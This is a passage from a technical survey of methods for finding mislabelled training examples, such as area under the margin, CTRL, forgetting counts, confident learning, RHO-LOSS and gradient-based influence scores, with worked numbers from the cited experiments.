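The score is an example's loss minus the mean loss of that epoch, averaged over all the cycles. Subtracting the mean shifts every example's loss by the same amount in each epoch, so the score ranks examples in the same order as the area under their loss curves during the cycles. This phase adds as many as 200 epochs to the initial training, before the final model is trained on the cleaned data.

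Huang and colleagues flagged as many images as there were wrong labels. With 20% symmetric noise and a ResNet-101, 95.47% of the flagged images were mislabelled on CIFAR-10, and 92.28% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). With 10% noise that always gave a class the same wrong label, precision was 91.56% on CIFAR-10 but only 64.68% on CIFAR-100. Their table gives a precision of 19.81% for a constant learning rate on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, about what random guessing would achieve. This is hard to reconcile with their plots for CIFAR-100, where a constant rate separates the most obvious wrong labels, so the table may exaggerate the benefit of cycling the learning rate.

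### Margins instead of losses

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, replace the loss with a margin. A network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. The margin is the logit z_y of the example's label minus the largest other logit, and the area under the margin (AUM) is its average over epochs:

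AUM_i = (1/T) Σ_t [z_y(t) − max_{k≠y} z_k(t)].

A low AUM is suspicious. The margin is positive when the network predicts the label and negative when it prefers another class.

Unlike the loss, the margin distinguishes a prediction spread over many classes from one concentrated on a class other than the label. If a network gives ten classes a probability of 0.1 each, the label has a loss of 2.30 and a margin of 0. If the label has 0.1 and one other class has 0.9, the loss is still 2.30, but the margin is −2.20. A difficult image should therefore look less suspicious when scored by AUM than by the area under the loss, if the network spreads its probability over several classes instead of concentrating it on one wrong class.

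Once the network has fitted a label, the loss adds almost nothing to the area, but the margin can stay large for hundreds of epochs and raise the average. Suppose a wrong label has a margin of −3 for 10 epochs and 8 for the next 190. Its AUM is 7.45, while a label with a margin of 8 throughout has an AUM of 8, and ordinary variation between fitted examples could hide the difference. Pleiss and colleagues avoid this by stopping before the first drop in the learning rate, which is epoch 150 of 300 on CIFAR-10. They also use smaller batches, which they found reduced memorisation.

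Averaging over epochs makes the ranking far more stable across networks. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the AUM rankings from networks of different depths and designs had rank correlations above 98%. The correlation was roughly 75% for the margin at a single epoch, the same as for the training loss. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging, and averaging the loss might make its ranking similarly stable.

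### Choosing a cut-off

AUM values differ too much between datasets for a fixed cut-off. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM, while on CIFAR-10 most negative values belonged to wrong labels. Pleiss and colleagues therefore create examples that are certainly mislabelled. In a dataset of N examples and c classes, they pick N/(c + 1) at random and assign them to a made-up extra class. A network can fit these labels only by memorising them. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of their AUMs, and the method flags every ordinary example at or below it. A second run puts different random examples in the extra class, so that those used in the first run can be checked too. Both runs stop about halfway, so together they take roughly as much compute as one normal training run.

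On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, removing the flagged images and retraining reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for training on only the correctly labelled images. With 40% asymmetric noise, test error fell only from 43.7% to 41.3%, because the cut-off was too low and missed many wrong labels.

A model that has learned label frequencies, but no individual labels, shows why. The extra class has a probability of 1/11 in a ten-class problem. For a picture of a truck, the margins are:

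| Label | 40% symmetric noise | 40% of trucks labelled "automobile" |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Wrong label | −2.60 | −0.41 |
| Extra class | −1.79 | −1.79 |

Under symmetric noise, wrong labels have lower margins than the extra class. Under asymmetric noise, they still rank below correct labels, but their margins are well above those of the extra class, so the extra class fails as a cut-off.

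This may also limit the method on real data. On Clothing1M, the shopping photographs described earlier, AUM removed 10.7% of the images. Huang and colleagues estimated that about 38% of the dataset's labels are wrong, so AUM removed at most 28% of the wrong labels. Even so, the test error fell from 33.5% to 29.6%.

*CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) instead groups the loss curves. It caps each loss at twice the logarithm of the number of classes (4.61 for ten classes), smooths the curves over five epochs, and divides the run into one, two or four windows. Within each window, it uses K-means to group the curves of examples that share a label, assigning each curve to the nearest of k average curves. It treats the group or groups with the largest area under the loss curve as mislabelled, then takes a vote across windows to classify each example.

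Yue and Jha prove that the average losses should differ in a simple case. The inputs come from two Gaussian clouds with centres v and −v and spread σ, and the classifier is logistic with weights θ. Let m be its output in favour of the true class. A correct label then has a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)), which is less than e^(−m), and a wrong label has a loss of log(1 + e^m), which is at least 1 − e^(−m). Averaging over the clouds gives

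average loss of wrong labels − average loss of correct labels ≥ 1 − 2exp(−θ·v + ½‖θ‖²σ²),

minus a sampling error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If θ = 2v, v has length 1 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.72. It is a loose bound, because the two losses differ by exactly m, which averages 2 here (ignoring a cap on the loss that the proof uses). The argument also treats the random part of each input as independent of the weights. This stops being true once the classifier memorises individual examples, and a gap between averages doesn't guarantee that individual losses separate.

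On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, CTRL correctly judged whether a label was right or wrong for 97.4% of examples. Confident learning, a method based on cross-validation, reached 92.6% and Co-teaching 85.1%, while flagging nothing would score 80.1%. On CIFAR-100 with 22% noise, CTRL reached 94.8%, confident learning 80.2% and Co-teaching 83.6%, while flagging nothing would score 77.9%. CTRL's whole procedure, including retraining on the cleaned data, takes about 2.5 times as long as normal training.

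CTRL needs no noise rate, but it must choose among 18 combinations of windows and groups. It scores each combination by multiplying the compactness of the groups by a power of a second measure, which is how well the network fits the labels CTRL would keep. Yue and Jha chose this power separately for each dataset. On CIFAR-100 at 22% noise, changing it from 0.25 to 1 lowered the accuracy from 94.8% to 85.2%. Clustering can also find meaningless groups. When Yue and Jha replaced K-means with a mixture of normal distributions on CIFAR-10 without added noise, the method flagged more than half of the training set.

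O2U-Net leaves the cut-off to the user, who can estimate the noise rate by checking a small random sample by hand. With 200 checked examples and a true rate of 20%, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Scores based on predictions

One can also discard the size of the loss and record only whether the network predicts the label. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often an example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified, judged against its given label:

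F_i = number of visits t at which the network predicts label i but no longer does so at visit t + 1.

Counting how often the network forgets an example needs no extra predictions, because each example is checked only when it comes up in a training batch. Examples that the network never learns rank as if it had forgotten them infinitely often.

When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were changed at random, the examples with the most forgetting events were mislabelled ones, and the network forgot every mislabelled example at least once or never learned it. But networks often forget correctly labelled examples too. On the original CIFAR-10, only 31.3% of the images had no forgetting events across all five training runs. The most forgotten images had unusual features, such as a truck against a brown background.

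A forgetting count does not measure how late the network learned a label. Both examples in the six-epoch table could have a count of zero, since the network may learn each label once and keep it. The score relies on the noisy updates of small-batch training, which seem to make the network forget wrong labels more easily. A related score, second-split forgetting time, doesn't need a record of the original run. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes measuring it by fine-tuning the network on held-out data and recording when the network forgets each original example.

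The signed entropy integral (SEI) combines the prediction with the network's uncertainty. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, start from the entropy H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. They give it a positive sign in epochs when the network predicts the given label and a negative sign otherwise, then add up the results:

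SEI_i = Σ_t ±H(p_i(t)).

A strongly negative total is suspicious. Difficult images with correct labels often start out negative and turn positive later, so the negative and positive parts of their total partly cancel. The cut-off again comes from an artificial extra class, but it is that class's average score instead of the 99th percentile. On PANDA, a dataset of prostate biopsy images, computing the score added 6.5% to the time per epoch.

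Signed entropy can make a label look less suspicious when the network predicts a different class more confidently. Suppose a network gives another class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. The signed entropy is −0.54. If the probability of that class rises to 0.99, the signed entropy is only −0.08, whereas the loss rises from 4.50 to 6.80. SEI therefore works best when predictions for mislabelled images remain uncertain, as they did in these experiments.

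### Comparisons on the same data

The published results for O2U-Net, CTRL and AUM are not comparable, because the experiments used different noise and measured different things. However, Li and colleagues tested AUM and SEI on the same images, with wrong labels modelled on a trained classifier's mistakes. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in per cent. ISIC is a dataset of skin lesions.

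| Method | ISIC, 20% noise | ISIC, 50% noise | PANDA, 20% noise | PANDA, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Normal mixture fitted to losses | 36.4 | 59.1 | 58.1 | 69.2 |
| Signed entropy, final epoch only | 44.6 | 63.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| AUM | 57.2 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 76.5 |
| SEI | 59.4 | 79.9 | 78.2 | 81.9 |

The signed entropy integral (SEI) sums an example's signed entropy over the whole training run, and it scored 15 to 25 points higher than signed entropy measured only at the end. SEI also beat the area under the margin (AUM) by 81.4% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100N, which contains real human labelling errors. At 50% noise, some of the methods did worse than simply flagging every example, which has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the noise rate.

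The SEI figures come from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, which may have helped SEI. With an ordinary ResNet-50, SEI still had a higher F1 score than the reported AUM result in 14 of 15 combinations of medical dataset and noise rate, but its advantage on ISIC at 20% noise shrank to 0.3 points.

### When the record has to start

Second-split forgetting time and O2U-Net can both start from the final model. O2U-Net can do so because its high learning rates undo some of the fitting. The other scores require losses or predictions saved during training, or checkpoints from which to recompute them. The record needn't be complete. When Yue and Jha kept only every eighth epoch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell by at most about 2 points. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, evenly spaced epochs worked better than the same number from the middle of the run.

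The early epochs matter most. On PANDA at 50% noise, SEI had an F1 score of 75.3% when Li and colleagues used only the first 50 epochs. Using 50 epochs but skipping the first 20 reduced the score to 50.8%, which is worse than flagging every example. Part of the drop may come from a badly placed cut-off, since F1 depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking.

There may be very little to record with a pretrained model, because it can fit many wrong labels within a single epoch, as Arazo and colleagues found on Clothing1M. But Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for 150 epochs, and in their plots the network's predictions still differed from most of the wrong labels at the end. Their results are therefore encouraging for pretrained models that don't readily fit wrong labels, but weak evidence about networks that fit every label.

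If a model fits wrong labels within a few epochs, one average per epoch is too coarse, and it makes sense to save the loss every time an example is visited. In a standard training loop, the loss on the first visit is computed before the model has trained on that example in this run. It is therefore useful even if the model memorises the label immediately, although the losses of examples visited early come from a less trained model than those of examples visited late.

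## Loss under a model that was not trained on the example

Scores taken from a normal training run have to catch a wrong label before the network memorises it. A model that never trains on the label cannot memorise it, so its loss on that example stays useful however long training lasts. Leaving out one example at a time would take 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10. Cross-validation needs only k:

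1. Divide the examples at random into k equal groups, called folds.
2. For each fold, train a new model on the other k − 1 folds.
3. Compute each example's loss under the one model that did not train on its fold.

With four folds, each model trains on three quarters of the data, so training all four takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary run with the same number of epochs. Ten folds raise this to about nine times, but each model trains on 90% of the data.

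If the resulting model still labels a photograph of a cat "dog", it did not learn this from that photograph's own label. It may have learned it from other photographs, though, because the remaining folds contain wrong labels at about the same rate and the model can memorise them.

### What the other wrong labels do

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, worked out how much noisy training labels can harm a network's predictions in the worst case. They assume that a large network trained to convergence reproduces the noise in its training data, so that it predicts class j for a new image of true class i with probability T_ij, the same entry of the transition matrix that produced the wrong labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier would behave this way, since it copies the label of the most similar training image, and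 that label is as likely to be wrong as any other.

The held-out example's own label comes from the same matrix, independently of the prediction. The two therefore agree with probability Σ_j T_ij². For symmetric noise at rate e over c classes, this is

P(agreement) = (1 − e)² + e²/(c − 1).

At e = 0.4 and c = 10, the prediction agrees with only 37.8% of the labels, although 60% of the labels are correct. The label and the prediction are both correct for 36% of examples, and they agree on a wrong class for another 1.8%.

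An obvious filter keeps the examples whose labels match the held-out prediction and flags the rest. At a noise rate of 40%, the formulas give:

| | Symmetric noise, ten classes | One wrong class per true class |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the prediction | 37.8% | 52.0% |
| Correct labels among those kept | 95.3% | 69.2% |
| Share of all correct labels kept | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Share of all wrong labels flagged | 95.6% | 60.0% |
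| Wrong labels among those flagged | 61.4% | 50.0% |

Under symmetric noise, the filter yields a fairly clean training set but discards two fifths of the correct labels. When all mislabelled examples of a class receive the same wrong label, the filter performs poorly on every measure. Half of the labels it flags are wrong, not much better than the 40% that random flagging would achieve.

When Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on half of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other half, the results followed these curves closely. Agreement was sometimes a little lower than predicted because the network also makes ordinary mistakes. At 70% symmetric noise, data augmentation prevented the network from fitting more than 58% of its training labels, but its predictions on the other half still followed the transition matrix. Low training accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the scoring model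 has ignored the noise.

Stopping training early helps. A model that has learned only the label frequencies always predicts the most common label, which here is the true class, so its predictions would match the 60% of labels that are correct and none of the others. Chen and colleagues filtered with a smaller ResNet-32 trained for only 50 epochs, and it did better than the formulas after a single pass.

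They also solve the agreement formula for e to estimate the noise rate, which is risky for the same reason. If the scoring model always predicted the true class, the 60% agreement would give an estimated noise rate of 23% when the true rate was 40%. The model's ordinary mistakes raise the estimate.

### Filtering more than once

Because one pass discards so many correct labels, Chen and colleagues repeat it, in a procedure called iterative noisy cross-validation (INCV). Each round works as follows:

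1. Divide the examples not yet selected into two halves.
2. Train a new network on one half plus everything selected in earlier rounds.
3. In the other half, select the examples whose labels match the prediction, and discard some of those with the highest loss.
4. Swap the halves and repeat steps 2 and 3.

The selected set has fewer wrong labels than the original data, so later networks fit less noise and identify more of the correct labels that earlier ones missed. At 50% symmetric noise, the formulas predict that one pass keeps half of the correct labels and that 90% of the labels it keeps are correct. After four rounds, INCV had kept about 90% of the correct labels, and still only about 10% of the selected labels were wrong. But a wrong label, once selected, stays in the training data for every later round, and the share of correct labels in the selected set fell slightly from round to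 round.

### Confident learning

Filtering by agreement treats a prediction made with a probability of 0.51 like one made with 0.99. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed from several older ideas, uses the held-out probabilities themselves. It first computes a threshold for each class j:

t_j = the average held-out probability of class j over all examples labelled j.

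It then fills in a matrix of counts, in which C_ij is the number of examples labelled i that probably belong to class j. An example counts towards class j if its predicted probability of class j is at least t_j. If it passes several thresholds, it counts only towards the most probable of those classes. If it passes none, it is not counted.

Here are ten examples, five labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog":

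| Given label | Held-out probability of the given label | Threshold | Counted as cat | Counted as dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.58 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 | 0.78 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The last "cat" has a probability of 0.90 of being a dog, which is above the dog threshold of 0.78, so it counts as a probable dog. The fourth "cat" has a probability of 0.60 of being a dog. The agreement filter would flag it because "dog" is still the most likely label, but confident learning would not, because the model usually gives dogs much higher probabilities than 0.60.

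To estimate the noise rate, the method rescales each row so that it sums to the number of examples with that label. The "cat" row becomes 3.75 and 1.25, and the "dog" row stays at 1 and 4. The off-diagonal entries add up to 2.25 out of 10, so the estimated noise rate is 22.5%.

The simplest rule for choosing which examples to remove is to remove every example counted off the diagonal, here the last one in each row. Pruning by class removes the estimated number of errors from each label, starting with the examples that have the lowest probability of their given label. Pruning by noise rate removes the estimated number of errors for each pair of given label i and suspected class j, starting with the examples that have the largest p_j − p_i. In this example, after rounding 1.25 down to 1, all three rules remove the same two examples.

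Northcutt and colleagues prove that the counts identify every wrong label even when the probabilities are somewhat inaccurate, as long as no inaccuracy moves a probability across its class threshold. The proof assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class, that each label is given at a higher rate to examples of its own class than to examples of any other class, and that no example passes more than one threshold.

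A model that reproduces label noise violates the condition on probabilities. Suppose Chen and colleagues' worst-case network gives every prediction a probability of 1. Every example then passes the threshold of its predicted class and no other, so confident learning reduces to the agreement filter and estimates a noise rate of 62% when the true rate is 40%. This is one reason to calibrate the probabilities, so that they match actual frequencies, before using them. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) supports this with tests on 19 tabular and text datasets, whose wrong labels came from crude rules such as marking a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". Those tests used a validation set free of wrong labels, which someone cleaning a real dataset often lacks.

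On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, the simplest pruning rule identified mislabelled images with 78% precision and 91% recall. When the errors were concentrated on fewer pairs of classes, with 60% of the possible confusions never occurring, precision was 77% and recall was 84%. In both settings, retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy from about 60% to 87%. At 70% noise, retraining reached only 32 to 42%, compared with 27 to 30% for ordinary training.

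### Checking the flags by hand

Confident learning became widely known through its use on published test sets, which many researchers had assumed to be correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the scoring models usually trained first on the ordinary training set and then on the test set with cross-validation. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Some of the results:

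| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed as wrong | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| AudioSet | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Precision averaged 51% over all ten datasets. Of the datasets in the table, MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the lowest error rates and also the lowest precision, as expected when there are few errors to find. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors people recognise in CIFAR-10 differ from those that confident learning produces. Some of the false alarms were correct labels on odd pictures, such as a close-up of part of a sewing machine or a runway seen from inside a cockpit.

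Nobody checked the examples that confident learning had not flagged, so the study could give only a lower bound on the error rate and could not measure recall.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, could measure how well this kind of model detects label errors because they reviewed all 400,000 pages of a dataset of scanned documents in 16 categories. They found that 11.8% of the labels in the test split were wrong or doubtful. They trained eleven different models on the training split and applied confident learning to the test split, so no model had been trained on the labels it was used to check. Depending on the model, the method estimated that 2.0 to 6.0% of the labels were wrong. It found 10.5 to 22.8% of the errors, and 40 to 57% of its flags were correct.

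### Errors that recur in every fold

Recall is so low on these documents because the models had learned the errors. Flagging every page whose prediction differed from its label found 23.5 to 38.4% of the wrong labels. For the rest, at least 61%, the models predicted the same wrong category without having seen the page's label. Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. Across the whole dataset, the review relabelled 3,878 "letter" pages, 3,253 of them as memos. A model can learn from the training split to classify certain memos as letters, and its predictions will then match the same wrong labels in the test split.

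Random folds all contain the same kinds of systematic error, so cross-validation does not expose it. In the earlier example where annotators label 30% of trucks "automobile", a held-out model still learns that frequency and gives the wrong label a loss of 1.20, however many folds there are. Cross-validation also misses backdoors, because the poisoned examples in the other folds are enough for the model to learn the trigger.

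A more accurate scoring model may be worse at finding label errors. LayoutLMv3 was the most accurate of Larson and Leach's models when judged by the original labels, but it found the smallest share of the wrong ones. *Pervasive Label Errors* describes a similar effect on test images with wrong labels, where larger networks were better than smaller ones at predicting the given label but worse at predicting the corrected one.

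Near-duplicates cause a related problem. Larson and Leach found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training split for 35.2% of the test pages. If both copies have the same wrong label, holding out one of them achieves little, just as leaving out one of two near-identical photographs did in the kernel example. More folds make this worse, because two copies end up in different folds about half of the time with two folds but 90% of the time with ten. Putting all copies into the same fold solves the problem, if one can find them.

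Confident learning does much better when the errors are less systematic. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels*, Li and colleagues ran it with four folds and a pretrained image network, as a baseline for their own method. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.967, and the reported precision and number of flagged examples imply that it found about 81% of the wrong labels. When they relabelled 40% of the examples in some classes as one similar class, the AUC fell to 0.919. On CIFAR-100, where they relabelled 40% of the examples in every class, it was only 0.691.

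### Whether holding out is worth the cost

Holding out examples sometimes adds little training time. The four extra trainings in Li and colleagues' comparison took about 23 minutes on one graphics card, because the network was pretrained and needed only ten epochs per fold. In Northcutt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, confident learning took under three hours including the final retraining, while INCV took more than 20 hours. The extra training is harder to justify for a model that takes weeks to train once.

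Holding examples out may also be unnecessary. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared held-out scores with scores saved during a single training run on all the data. They used image and tabular datasets with both artificial and real label errors. For each method, they flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. Holding examples out did not consistently improve detection, and most methods other than confident learning did better with scores from models that had trained on the example.

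This is plausible, since a record of the whole run includes the early epochs and the network trains on all the data. The score that Pickler and colleagues found most reliable averages each class's predicted probability over all epochs, then subtracts the logarithm for the most probable other class from the logarithm for the given label. Averaging probabilities instead of margins reduces the influence of late epochs. The earlier label with a margin of −3 for 10 epochs and 8 for the next 190 had an average margin of 7.45. With two classes, its average probability is 0.952, which corresponds to a margin of only 3.0.

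No method was best everywhere in this benchmark. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier comparisons with the same result, including one in which the performance of even strong methods based on confident learning varied a lot between datasets. Its method therefore combines several detectors and uses the general properties of a dataset to learn how much weight to give each.

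### Reference models

If the errors are the same in every fold, the scoring model has to be trained on different data. One option is to have people carefully check a small set of examples, train a reference model on that set alone, and compute the loss of every other example under it. A reference model that was never trained on a memo labelled "letter" is likely to give such an example a high loss. The reference loss also stays the same while the main model trains, so a wrong label can still have a high reference loss after the main model has memorised it.

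A model trained on a few thousand clean examples predicts badly, so its loss is high for many correct labels too. The choice between a small clean set and a large noisy one depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors do little harm to a scoring model if its training is stopped early, so the large set will often be better. If the errors are systematic, even a mediocre reference model trained on the clean set may be preferable. Unchecked reference data from the same annotators probably contain the same mistakes.

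Reference models are also used to choose what to train on, with a different score. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) introduces RHO-LOSS, which ranks examples by their excess loss:

excess loss = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model.

A high excess means that the current model has not yet learned an example that is predictable from other data. Some made-up losses show how this differs from the reference loss alone:

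| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, not yet learned | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| Correct label, already learned | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Wrong label, not yet memorised | 3.60 | 3.50 | 0.10 |
| Wrong label, memorised | 0.02 | 3.50 | −3.48 |

RHO-LOSS would train on the example in the top row and skip the others, which is sensible. But a low excess is poor evidence of a wrong label, because the two middle rows are nearly the same. The reference loss separates the wrong labels from the correct ones in all four rows. Once the main model has fitted everything, its own losses are close to zero and the excess is simply the reference loss with a minus sign, so the most negative values are the suspicious ones. (It then resembles Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, with log probabilities in place of probabilities.)

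The excess loss has a justification in probability theory. Let D be the data the model has already seen and H the held-out set, and write L for the negative log probability of a label. For a model that learns exactly by Bayes' rule, training on one more example (x, y) lowers the total loss on H by

L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; D and H).

This follows from factoring the joint probability of y and the labels in H in two ways, starting with either y or the labels in H. So the most useful example is the one whose label becomes much more predictable once the model is also trained on H. Computing the second term would require constant retraining, so RHO-LOSS replaces it with the loss under a model trained on H alone.

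The method takes fairly little compute. In the workshop version, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), the reference model scores each training example once, before the main training begins. At each step, the algorithm draws a large batch, subtracts the stored reference losses from the current ones and trains on the examples with the largest differences. The reference model can be small, but *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) notes that its estimates improve as the held-out set grows.

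People sometimes train the reference model on the full training set to avoid setting data aside. *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights* (2025) tests RHO-LOSS with both kinds of reference. For finding wrong labels, a reference trained on the full set loses the main advantage of a held-out one, because it was trained on the suspect label and may have memorised it.

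The term "holdout loss" can also mean the loss on the trusted examples. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses it in this sense and looks for the subset of a language model's fine-tuning data that leads to the lowest loss on a small, high-quality set. An exact search would have to train a model on every possible subset, which means more than a million models for 20 examples. The method instead estimates each example's contribution through in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

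## What a fully fitted network still reveals

Someone who takes over a trained model may receive its training data but no early checkpoints, and may be unable to train it again. If the model has already fitted its wrong labels, any remaining signal of which labels are wrong has to come from its final parameters. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels*, a preliminary paper dated November 2026, Li and colleagues measured how well different scores find wrong labels under these conditions.

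The experiments used two image networks pretrained on ImageNet, ViT-S (a small vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network), each fine-tuned for 40 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. The wrong labels were human errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, errors from web searches for food photographs, and symmetric noise at 20 to 60%. Combining 11 sets of labels with the two networks gave 22 settings. Training was repeated five times in each setting, and 5,000 random training examples were scored.

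### Ranking and flagging after the fit

After 2 epochs, ViT-S had fitted few of the wrong labels, and after 40 it had fitted nearly all of them. The table shows the AUC of the loss at both points, and the share of examples whose label differs from the model's prediction:

| Labels | Wrong | Loss AUC, epoch 2 | Loss AUC, epoch 40 | Label differs, epoch 2 | Label differs, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
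| CIFAR-10, human majority vote | 8.3% | 0.990 | 0.880 | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one human annotator | 16.5% | 0.993 | 0.842 | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, noisiest human labels | 39.4% | 0.980 | 0.757 | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 20.3% | 0.999 | 0.929 | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 58.4% | 0.992 | 0.757 | 61.0% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3% | 0.932 | 0.799 | 42.0% | 0.0% |

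Flagging every example whose label differs from the prediction does not work on a fully fitted network, because the network predicts the labels it was trained on, including the wrong ones. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10 and the human labels of CIFAR-100, this rule found at most about 1% of the wrong labels with either network.

Ranking examples by loss works less well once a network has fitted all its training labels, but it still works to some extent, since wrong labels can keep a higher loss than right ones even when both losses are tiny. In the noisiest CIFAR-10 set, 40.2% of the training labels are wrong, compared with 69.4% among the 29.8% of images with the highest final loss. But the final losses don't show where to set the cutoff, and the 29.8% figure came from a different method.

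Fitted language models retained much less of the ranking. In nine text-classification settings, the AUC of the final loss averaged 0.564. For DeBERTa trained on news articles with human labels, the AUC was 0.460, so correctly labelled examples tended to have a slightly higher loss than mislabelled ones.

### Scores based on the size of the gradient

The gradient norm ‖∇ℓ_i‖ measures how strongly a training step on example i would change the parameters. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) write the gradient for a classifier's last layer as the product of two vectors, the prediction error p − e_y and the features that enter the layer. Here p holds the predicted probabilities, and e_y has a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. If the given label has probability p_y, the length of the error vector lies between 1 − p_y and √2(1 − p_y). When p_y is close to 1, the loss −log p_y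 is also about 1 − p_y. For example, a label with probability 0.998 has a loss of 0.002 and an error of length 0.002 to 0.003. The error signals for the lower layers come from the same vector, so their gradients shrink too. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the gradient norm of the final ViT-S had an AUC of 0.748, slightly below that of the loss.

Self-influence estimates how much an example's own loss would rise if training left the example out. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) gives the usual formula,

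∇ℓ_iᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In least squares this comes to 2r_i²h_i, the squared residual times twice the leverage. The actual rise is r_i²/(1 − h_i)² − r_i², which is close to 2r_i²h_i only if the leverage is small. In the earlier cubic fit to five points, the corrupted point had a leverage of 0.986 and a residual of 0.07. The formula gives 0.01, while leaving the point out would raise its squared error by almost 25. So the formula omits the division by 1 − h_i, the very correction that kept the leave-one-out residual large as the fit became exact.

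Large networks add further errors. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in very small networks, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, so they added a small constant to it. When they widened the network from 8 to 50 units, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. They measured influence on test examples rather than self-influence, but both calculations use the inverse Hessian.

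TracIn avoids the Hessian by adding up influence over the training run. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single step on example z with learning rate η, which changes the weights w by −η∇ℓ(w, z). To first order, this lowers the loss on another example z' by η∇ℓ(w, z)·∇ℓ(w, z'). TracIn sums these reductions over all the steps that used z, or, to save computation, over a few checkpoints. Setting z' = z gives the self-influence version,

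TracIn_i = Σ_c η_c ‖∇ℓ_i(w_c)‖²,

where w_c and η_c are the weights and learning rate at checkpoint c. With a single checkpoint, this is just the squared gradient norm. That single-checkpoint version is the self-influence score that Li and colleagues tested on the final model, and its AUC of 0.747 on the noisiest labels was almost the same as that of the gradient norm.

When computed from several checkpoints, TracIn is closely related to the area under the loss curve. In the kernel example with one flipped label among five, the squared gradient norm is proportional to the squared residual. The integral of the squared residual over the run is 2.07 for the flipped example and 0.36 for each of the others, even though all five residuals end at zero. Late checkpoints contribute almost nothing to these totals.

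Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to the wrong class with the highest probability under a model trained on clean data. They then trained a ResNet-56 to 99.6% training accuracy, so it must have fitted at least 96% of the wrong labels. Over 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of the TracIn ranking, compared with less than 50% for Hessian-based self-influence. Pruthi and colleagues used only last-layer gradients, from checkpoints 30 epochs apart.

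The directions of the gradients can also help identify wrong labels while a network is memorising them. Bathula and Joshi measured how many directions the last-layer gradients spread over, using the effective rank (the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues of the gradients' scatter matrix). The effective rank rises while the network fits wrong labels, because each needs its own unusual correction, and falls afterwards. At the peak, they scored each example by how much removing it would lower the effective rank. Among the 100 highest-scoring examples, 69 to 96% had wrong labels under synthetic noise, and 94% under human noise. But this signal also weakens once the last layer has fitted the labels.

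### Comparing gradient patterns

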